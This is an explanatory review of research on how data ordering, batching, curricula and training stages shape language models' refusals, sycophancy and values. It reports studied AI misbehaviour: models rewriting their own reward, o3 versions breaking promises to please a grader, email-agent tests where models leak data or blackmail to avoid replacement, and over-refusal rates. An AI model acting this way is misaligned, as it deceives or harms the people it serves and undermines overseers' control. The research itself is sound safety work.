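The software starts more prompts than one update needs and stops generation once enough answers are complete. It trains the model on those answers, then uses the updated model to answer the remaining prompts. The main version of the software discards unfinished answers and starts them again. To avoid neglecting slow prompts, it loads no new ones until it has used every prompt in the current group. Training therefore tends to move from short answers to long ones within each group.

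Zhang and colleagues measured speed and performance on logic puzzles and mathematics. In a test of generation speed, the share of idle capacity fell from 74% to 5.8%, although output per second rose by only 7.6%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached the same score on the puzzles with 41% fewer samples. After 600 updates, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23.3% of the problems in the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 19.7% for ordinary training. On the easier GSM8K problems it did worse, with 92.0% against 95.2%. (The paper's text assigns the AIME scores in the opposite order, but its table fits its other claims.)

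Sorting by length doesn't explain all of SortedRL's gains. In ordinary training on the mathematics problems, the model made four updates from each set of answers, so the later updates used answers written by an older version of the model. SortedRL used answers from more recent versions. When the researchers generated all the answers first and sorted them afterwards, the model learned the puzzles more slowly than with the full method.

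Too much grouping lowered the model's puzzle scores. This happened when the software loaded eight batches of prompts at a time and the model spent long stretches on short answers. With two batches at a time, the results were close to those of ordinary training.

Grouping can also change the learning signal itself. The method used for the puzzles scores each answer relative to the others in its batch:

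$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}},$$

where R_i is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above average. Suppose a batch contains only correct refusals, each with a reward of 1. The average is also 1, so none of the refusals gets any reinforcement. If the same refusals shared a batch with essays that earned 0.5 on average, all of them would.

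Refusals usually finish early, so such a scheduler could well put them in the same batches when training includes both harmful and harmless requests. This grouping might weaken the effect of refusals on what the model learns, whereas in SFT with a batch average it would strengthen that effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't train on refusals or measure safety, so this is a prediction from the formula.

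### The one comparison that measured safety

The best available safety figures come from the control experiment in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, which repeated the paper's ordinary training on harmless tasks without length grouping. The table gives averages over three task orders, with one seed.

| | Mistral, grouped | Mistral, not grouped | Llama, grouped | Llama, not grouped |
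|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 69.6% | 71.2% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | 3.9% | 4.9% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Updates per task | 936 | 1,032 | 936 | 1,032 |

For both models, attack success was slightly higher without grouping. The differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the same study, and the control had only one seed, so they could easily be noise.

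The control also differed in more than grouping. It used the software from the safety experiments, which added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000. The researchers excluded these examples from the loss, but they still took up places in the batches. An epoch therefore took 344 updates instead of 312, and an average update trained on about 14.5 examples instead of 16. These changes could have added to any effect of grouping or offset it. The researchers acknowledge that the small differences don't prove the two procedures equivalent.

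Neither procedure trained the model on refusals, which is a more basic limitation. Each task also had its own stage, so the sampler could only group code with code or summaries with summaries. The control suggests that grouping harmless examples within a task has at most a modest effect on safety, but it provides no evidence about what happens when a sampler separates short refusals from long answers.

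The same study shows how the way losses are averaged can give safety data more weight than its share of the examples. In the runs with supervised replay, the software averaged the loss on safety examples separately from the loss on task examples, then added the two averages. Only one in eleven examples was a safety example, but in any mini-batch with at least one, the safety examples together carried as much weight as all the task examples. This may help explain why supervised replay made Mistral refuse so many harmless requests, though the researchers didn't try other weights.

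### Batch size and learning rate

Packing puts more examples into each update. With the mixture of refusals and essays, a batch of eight packed rows would contain about 52 examples. Research on batch size therefore gives some idea of how packing might affect safety.

The clearest figures come from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which reports on Llama 2 7B Chat after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 judged highly harmful. Before fine-tuning, that share was 0.3%.

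| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Larger batches preserved more safety up to a size of 64, with no further gain beyond that. But every run lasted one epoch, so a model trained with batches of 128 received an eighth as many updates as one trained with batches of 16. Larger batches may have protected refusals because the model was updated fewer times, not because each update averaged over more examples. The learning rate had a larger effect, roughly doubling the harmful share at every batch size.

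Larger batches can sometimes harm safety more than small ones. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, chosen because they were especially damaging to safety. Harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. It also rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then levelled off. With only 100 examples, a batch size of 20 gives just five updates per epoch, so we can't infer much from this experiment about the safest batch size for a dataset of thousands.

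*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that the safety loss from training on harmless data often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and new skills. By carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, the researchers reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% while keeping the models useful. They identified unsafe answers by matching keywords, which can mistake an unusually phrased refusal for compliance. Because they tuned several settings, the improvement can't be attributed to batch size alone.

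More recent results cast doubt on how widely that optimism applies. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lose substantially more safety on most tasks. The higher rate also generally improved task accuracy, so a developer who chose settings by task performance would tend to pick the less safe model. Mistral, which started with the weakest safety training, lost a lot of safety even at the lower rate.

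If packing works like a larger batch, turning it on without changing other settings might reduce the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data. But developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, which could cancel the benefit. There is little direct evidence either way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* noted in 2025 that researchers usually ran fine-tuning safety experiments only once, with one choice of settings, and had rarely examined the learning rate or the optimizer.

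### The missing experiment

No one appears to have trained the same assistant on a mixture of short refusals and long helpful answers, once in random batches and once in batches grouped by length, and compared how often each version refuses. Both versions would need the same number of examples per batch and the same number of updates. The grouped batches should come in random order, so that the experiment doesn't also test the effect of ordering examples from short to long.

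Repeating both versions with a loss that weights every token equally would show whether the averaging caused any difference, as it did in the speech model. If the arithmetic is a good guide, length grouping should make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, when the software averages over each batch, and should have much less effect when all tokens count equally. With five seeds for each of the four combinations, the experiment would take 20 fine-tuning runs, far fewer than the 150 models Chang and colleagues trained to measure the effect of a shuffle.

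## Do curricula and training stages affect sycophancy?

A model's sycophancy changes considerably from one training stage to the next, but the evidence doesn't show whether the order of the stages causes these changes. Curricula for preference data can improve a model's answers, but the main experiments on two recent curricula didn't test sycophancy or refusal.

### Sorting preference data from easy to hard

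A preference pair is easy if one answer is clearly better than the other. Many preference datasets include a score for each answer, usually from another language model. The simplest measure of difficulty is therefore the gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer,

$$M = s_c - s_r.$$

The curriculum orders pairs from easy to hard by the gap between their two scores, starting with the widest gaps, such as 9 and 3, and ending with the narrowest, such as 7.5 and 7. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly half the gaps in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs, are below one point. Another measure of difficulty is the DPO loss of an already trained model, where a high loss marks a hard pair. This takes more compute because a model has to process every pair.

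When the gap between the preferred and rejected answers is narrow, DPO can make both less likely, because the loss can still fall as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easier pairs, starting with the widest gaps, then switches to SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 hardest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Llama 3 model's win rate was 36.7% with MixDPO and 16.8% with ordinary DPO. After correcting for answer length, the rates were 14.4% and 9.4%. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, MixDPO did worse than ordinary DPO, with a win rate of 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

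These figures combine the effect of sorting with that of the switch to SFT. A chart in the paper shows that sorting alone also beat random order on AlpacaEval 2. But the final SFT stage had a large effect of its own. When the researchers moved about half of the pairs into it, the win rate dropped to 2.6%.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, made a cleaner comparison. They combined the score gap with a measure of how hard the prompt is. A model writes ten answers to each prompt, and the prompt counts as hard if some answers are much more predictable to another model than others. They split each measure into three levels and trained on the resulting nine groups of pairs one after another. Their control used the same stages but assigned pairs to them at random.

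| Training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2% | 28.6% | 8.15 |
| Stages filled at random | 34.5% | 27.8% | 8.08 |
| Sorted by score gap | 38.5% | 32.1% | 8.28 |
| Sorted by gap and prompt, best fixed order | 41.2% | 35.1% | 8.48 |
| Model's progress determines the next group | 41.8% | 35.6% | 8.52 |

The best fixed order beat random stages by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard. The standard deviation across five seeds was about one point, so the difference is probably not due to chance. In comparisons with ordinary DPO, human judges preferred this curriculum's answers 58% of the time and ordinary DPO's 27% of the time.

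The learning rate may explain part of the gain. Li and colleagues used cosine decay, so if one schedule covered the whole run, the model trained on the easy pairs at a high learning rate and on the hardest pairs at a very low one. The curriculum would then have partly the same effect as removing the hard pairs. Training from hard to easy on the same schedule, or from easy to hard at a constant rate, would help separate the effect of the order from that of the learning rate.

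Both papers measured the quality of chat answers, mostly by asking a judge which of two answers it preferred. A model could win more of these comparisons while also flattering users more. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that earlier research found people and preference models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

### Where sycophancy appears in training

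Because of such findings, researchers often blame preference optimization for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues checked this by testing three openly documented models at each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Llama 3.1). All three went through SFT and then preference optimization. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 had a final stage of reinforcement learning, while the final SmolLM3 was made by merging two earlier versions.

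The researchers used three tests. In SycEval, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives objections, which sometimes cite an invented paper. The test measures how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The opinion test shows the model a user's stated view and measures how often the model sides with it, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT mostly uses requests for personal advice and measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

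| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
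| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference optimization raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after SFT as at the end of training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

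The stage that matters most depends on the kind of sycophancy. Social sycophancy rose sharply by the end of SFT in all three models. Olmo 3's base model validated the user in 26% of its answers to open-ended advice questions, or 47% of its coherent ones. After SFT, it did so in 84% of its answers, compared with 19% of answers written by people.

Agreement with opinions rose at different stages of training in the three models. In Tülu 3, most of the increase came during SFT. SmolLM3 had already reached 96% in an extra stage before SFT. Olmo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came during the final reinforcement learning stage, after preference optimization.

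On factual questions, SFT appears to have made the models less sycophantic only in mathematics. Tülu 3 abandoned correct mathematical answers 28% of the time after SFT, down from 55% in the base model, while its rate on medical questions rose from 61% to 80%. SmolLM3 showed the same pattern, but Olmo 3's medical rate hardly changed.

The averages also make later stages look less important than they were. Yang and colleagues report that Olmo 3's opinion score after SFT was 85% of its final score. But an even-handed model would score 50%, and after SFT Olmo 3's score was only 68% as far above 50% as it was at the end. Olmo 3's average ELEPHANT score rose by only four points during DPO. But on posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of answers that validated the poster rose by 14 points and the share that avoided direct guidance rose by 18, while the share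 that accepted the poster's framing fell by 17.

### Which datasets look sycophantic from the inside

To trace the behavior to particular datasets, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity. They took 450 opinion questions and ran each model on them twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other answer. The average difference in activity at one layer gives a direction,

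$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[a(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a(p_i, c_i^{-})\bigr],$$

where a is the activity on prompt p_i with the agreeing answer c⁺ or the disagreeing answer c⁻. A training example x then gets the score

$$s(x) = \bigl(\bar a(x) - \mu\bigr)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where ā(x) is the average activity over the example's answer and μ is the average over all the training data scored. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than average.

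The researchers tested the direction by adding it to the models' activity on 20 new prompts. A judge's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3. When they added the direction at a different layer, Olmo 3's score rose to 35.

The table shows the post-training datasets at the extremes. The scores are comparable only within a model.

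| Model | Two highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Summaries (+0.092), OpenHermes 2.5 instructions (+0.068) | Tool-use transcripts (−0.024) |
| Olmo 3 | School mathematics about invented people (+0.168), Python tasks with invented people (+0.164) | Tool use (−0.085) |
| Tülu 3 | School mathematics about invented people (+0.072), OpenMath word problems (+0.069) | OpenAssistant conversations (−0.020) |

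The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from SFT. Average scores were similar for SFT and preference data in SmolLM3, higher for SFT in Tülu 3, and higher for preference data in Olmo 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training.

It's doubtful that these scores measure sycophancy. In a typical example from Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the answer just works out the averages. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data tends to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may respond to style as well as to agreement. The ranking for Tülu 3 also depends heavily on which version of the model is used. Rankings from the base and final versions correlated at only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for Olmo 3.

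Yang and colleagues say that the scores don't establish causes. A direct test would be to remove a high-scoring dataset and retrain the model. The method also can't score the reinforcement learning stage, where Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, because the published data for that stage contains no answers.

### Order or content?

The study can't separate the effect of the order of stages from the effect of their content, because all three models had SFT before preference optimization. SFT might raise social sycophancy just as much if it came last, since it has far more examples. Yang and colleagues also point out that stronger models wrote much of the SFT data. Those models had already been through preference optimization, so some of the sycophancy attributed to SFT could have come from that earlier training.

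There is still a reason to expect the order to matter when one of the stages is reinforcement learning. In a common method, the update makes each answer more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average for the same prompt. If a share p of the answers flatter the user and their average advantage is Ā, the share changes with each batch by about

$$\Delta p \approx \kappa\eta \, p \, \bar A,$$

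where κη is a constant that depends on the training settings. Suppose one version of SFT leaves a model that flatters in 2% of its answers and another leaves one that does so in 40%. With the same average advantage, flattery at first grows twenty times as fast in the second model. If the model never flatters, there is nothing to reinforce.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy in which a trait had no effect on reward but tended to occur in high-quality answers. Training made the trait more common. The trait became rarer when it tended to occur in poor answers, and its frequency stayed the same when no answers had it. A model could therefore become more flattering even if flattery itself isn't rewarded, simply because its better answers also happen to be warmer.

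Larger models show some of the same regularity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model's state after SFT to predict how much each part of the reward would rise during reinforcement learning. Across 318 runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. How common a behavior was after SFT helped predict its later frequency, but reinforcement learning could still change that frequency dramatically. The predictions improved when they also took into account how strongly the reward favored the behavior.

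This suggests that stage order has a testable effect, because reinforcement learning can only amplify flattery introduced by SFT if the SFT came first.

### From flattery to reward tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) is sometimes taken as evidence that sycophancy early in training leads to worse behavior later. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks with flaws that a model could exploit for reward, beginning with flattery and moving on to more serious exploits. In a small fraction of trials, models that had completed the series then rewrote their own reward, although they had not been trained to do so.

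The researchers called the series a curriculum, but a model further along in it has also had more practice at exploiting flaws, so comparing it with a model that stopped earlier shows the effect of exposure. Showing that order mattered would require comparing it with models trained on the same tasks for the same number of updates, but with the tasks shuffled or reversed.

The order could well have mattered, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. A model may never try a complicated exploit until learning simpler ones has made it more likely to look for flaws. If so, it would learn less from the same tasks in reverse order, because it would face the hardest ones first and have no successful attempts to reinforce.

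### Longer and more varied reinforcement learning

Later research examined whether models learn to pursue the approval of their grader, the program or model that scores their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

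They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. If the grader's preferences don't affect a model's behavior, believing that the grader would approve should not make the model break the promise more often.

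| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed little over the run.

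This is evidence about the length of training, since later versions have had more training. The order of the tasks stayed the same and there was only one run, so the study can't show whether another order would have produced the same trend. Siding with a grader is also different from sycophancy, because in these tests the late model often sided with the grader against the user. Such a model would presumably flatter users or contradict them depending on which it believed the grader rewarded.

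The trend may not hold across models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in that same stage. If both studies used the same variant of Olmo 3, reinforcement learning can make a model more agreeable without making it more responsive to its grader.

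The variety of tasks may matter as well as their number. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

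If a run has 1,000 updates spread across 10 kinds of task, a habit useful for only one kind gets about 100 updates to develop. With 100 kinds, it gets about 10. Reasoning about the grader can help with every kind, so all 1,000 updates can strengthen it in either case. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about the grader could dominate after training even when it was very rare at the start, if the tasks were varied enough.

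The prediction is about the mix of tasks, not their order. Adding new kinds of task late in a run changes both, so a developer would need a second run with the same tasks mixed from the start to separate the two effects.

### An experiment on order alone

None of these studies trained models on identical data in different orders and then measured their sycophancy. The easiest way to start would be to run SycEval and the opinion questions on Chang and colleagues' 75 pairs of models, which would show how much sycophancy varies between shuffles.

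Testing a curriculum would require new training. Starting from one SFT model, researchers could run DPO on the same pairs in four arrangements: random order, wide gap to narrow, narrow to wide, and batches sorted by gap but presented in random order. Every run would complete a full epoch and use the same reference model. Five seeds per arrangement would make 20 runs. If sycophancy varies between shuffles about as much as refusal did in Chang and colleagues' models, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, five runs per arrangement could reliably detect a difference of roughly four points.

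Before training, the researchers could check whether a curriculum is likely to matter. In all three of Yang and colleagues' models, preferred answers scored slightly higher on the sycophancy direction than rejected ones. If this difference in sycophancy is larger in pairs with wide score gaps, a curriculum would put the pairs that most favor sycophancy first, when the learning rate is high.

The tests should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would look ideal. In Yang and colleagues' results, the final Olmo 3 gave up correct answers in 68% of the exchanges where the user wrongly objected and corrected wrong answers in 72% of those where the user rightly objected, so it barely distinguished between good and bad objections.

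The simplest test of block order would use only SFT, where the objective is the same throughout. Researchers could place a few hundred examples of the assistant politely correcting a mistaken user before the other data, after it, or mixed throughout. If sycophancy behaves like refusal, the model should lose most of what it learned from these examples when they come first.

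## Which has more say over a model's values, early or late training?

Late training can change a model's values quickly if its examples clearly favor one side, although some training methods limit how far the model can move. If the later examples are ambiguous, earlier training often determines what the model learns from them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed the content of the training data as well as its order, so it is limited evidence about the effect of order alone.

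Either early or late training could plausibly have more influence. Later updates partly overwrite earlier ones, which is why models lose refusals when they are trained on other tasks afterwards. But later training starts from the weights that earlier training produced, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak results also suggest that early training has more influence, since the pretraining run had a much larger effect than the shuffle on which prompts a model answered.

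Nathan Hu commented on experiments in which further training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in Haiku, Anthropic's small Claude model. He took this as support for the idea that long-run incentives matter more than the starting point, especially in less capable models. But he also pointed to evidence of "value crystallization" in more capable models, whose early values may become fixed.

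### Opinions tracked through training

*Value Drifts* followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The researchers tested them at many points during training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, keeping those that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, and dropping those with a factual answer, such as the current immigration rate.

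Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic T is the average of these estimates,

$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\bigr],$$

where s is one of the three stances, x a question and y an answer. The researchers measured how much each stance changed during a training stage and what fraction of the stage had passed when it came close to its highest or lowest point. When two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with 92%.

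SFT changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, and that share was near its peak after 9% of the training. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, the same model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its supportive share rose by 0.15.

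These changes reflect the data. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the opinions were a side effect.

In a shuffled dataset, the first 9% of examples resembles the rest, so any other 9% would probably have taught the model the same neutrality. The speed of the change therefore doesn't mean that the first examples had a special influence.

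The researchers then continued training with preference optimization on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference copy, and it mostly stops changing the model once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. The table shows how much the neutral share changed on three topics after training on UltraFeedback.

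| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The paper calls these changes minimal. Most are small next to the 0.38 change from SFT on WildChat, but a drop of 0.24 is larger than the 0.15 rise in support that the paper treats as a real effect of Alpaca. Preference optimization left most of the effect of SFT in place, but all nine changes moved the models away from neutrality.

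### A stronger signal in the later data

Preference optimization may have had little effect on the model's values because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone.

To test this, the researchers built a dataset of paired answers that differed widely in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a large Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as preferred, and the other marked the opposing ones.

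When the preference data favored supportive responses, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's share of supportive responses on immigration by 0.53, more than SFT on WildChat had raised its share of neutral ones. SimPO raised the supportive share by 0.15, and PPO hardly changed it with either version of the data.

DPO was less effective when it pushed against the stance the model had learned in SFT. When the preference data favored opposition, the model shifted partway toward it but didn't adopt it as its main stance. According to the paper's conclusion, preference optimization can override the values set by SFT, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

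A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. The DPO loss depends on how much the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have changed since the start of the stage. Suppose training multiplies those odds by eight, which lowers the loss equally whatever the starting odds. A stance the model took 50% of the time rises to 89%, but one it took 5% of the time rises only to 30% and remains a minority view.

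How much a model's values change during PPO depends partly on a setting the developer chooses. The loss includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and the values drifted further when the researchers reduced that penalty. Early values can therefore survive because the later stage is designed to preserve them.

The study gives some support to both expectations. SFT largely determined the outcome of the preference optimization that followed, but it also came after pretraining and quickly changed the base models' stances. To test whether SFT had this influence because of its place in the order, the researchers would have to train on the same opinions in both stages and swap which side each stage favored.

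### What Gemini already did after SFT

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) found surprisingly little sign that reinforcement learning strongly influences the final model. Reinforcement learning is often the last stage of training, so its influence should be strong if the latest training always has the most effect. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the released models.

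The tests covered unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also used automated raters to look for unwanted behavior in answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts. Across the tests, the SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones.

The researchers did not expect this, and they warn that it may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. They also say many of the problems raters flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which could have hidden real differences between the models.

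Readers of the post raised other objections. One suggested that Google's safety-related reinforcement learning might be weak, in which case the result would be poor evidence of what a stronger final stage could do. The tests might also have missed the properties that reinforcement learning changed. Other readers asked exactly what counted as SFT and how much of the behavior was already present after pretraining. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining.

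SFT can also pass on the effects of another model's reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), studied three unwanted traits in Gemini: it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, doubted that the year was 2026, and expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong.

Researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not with Olmo 3's usual answers, which came from two other companies' models. Pretraining had therefore not locked in either trait.

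Negative emotion depended much less on who wrote the answers. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and it was lower still when they trained Olmo's base model on the same data. Pretraining may therefore have contributed to this trait.

Replacing the answers in suspicious examples worked better than removing the examples. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Date confusion appeared when Gemini's answers were used for only these prompts, and disappeared when Olmo's answers replaced them. But dropping the same prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect. The pattern was similar for blackmail and the 5% of prompts whose answers involved role-play.

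Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed its post-training when it wrote these answers, as had the models that wrote much of the SFT data in the sycophancy study. The data in a model's first stage of post-training may therefore reflect the final stage of another model's post-training.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

A cleaner test of early influence is to give two models different early training and then the same later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this with preferences about cheese. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. A model specification, or spec, is a developer's document describing how a model should behave.

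The researchers wrote two specs that explained the same preferences differently. In one, the model preferred cream cheese to Brie because it valued affordable things, and in the other because it valued American culture. They trained one Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents discussing the first spec and another on documents discussing the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

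The first model came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data fitted either explanation, and each model generalized according to the one it had already learned. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese data showed the values less strongly. The results are averages over four seeds.

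Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
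| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when fine-tuning data was scarce. The researchers varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the amount of document data fixed. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data for a similar result. But with enough examples containing written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions scored close to zero there, so a harder test might still show a difference.

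This is strong evidence that early training can change what later examples teach, but it doesn't show that the documents had to come first. Li and colleagues would need to train on the same documents after the fine-tuning data, or mix the two, to find out how much of the benefit came from the order.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

Ordinary pretraining text contains many accounts of how AI behaves, including fiction about machines that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's own choices. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI behaved either well or badly in a high-stakes situation.

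The test consists of 4,174 questions, each asking the model to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer to avoid being shut down. On questions related to the added documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% with documents about well-behaved AI and 51% with documents about badly behaved AI. On questions from sources that the researchers had not used for the documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI had no effect.

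All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included about 176,000 safety examples. This large amount of later training did not erase the difference between them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, so they did little to directly counter what the models had learned in pretraining about deception or power-seeking.

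Surprisingly, after post-training, the model pretrained on examples of bad behavior chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior might make that behavior easier for later training to target. If so, the early data affected the model's final values without teaching it the values the data depicted.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of data on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

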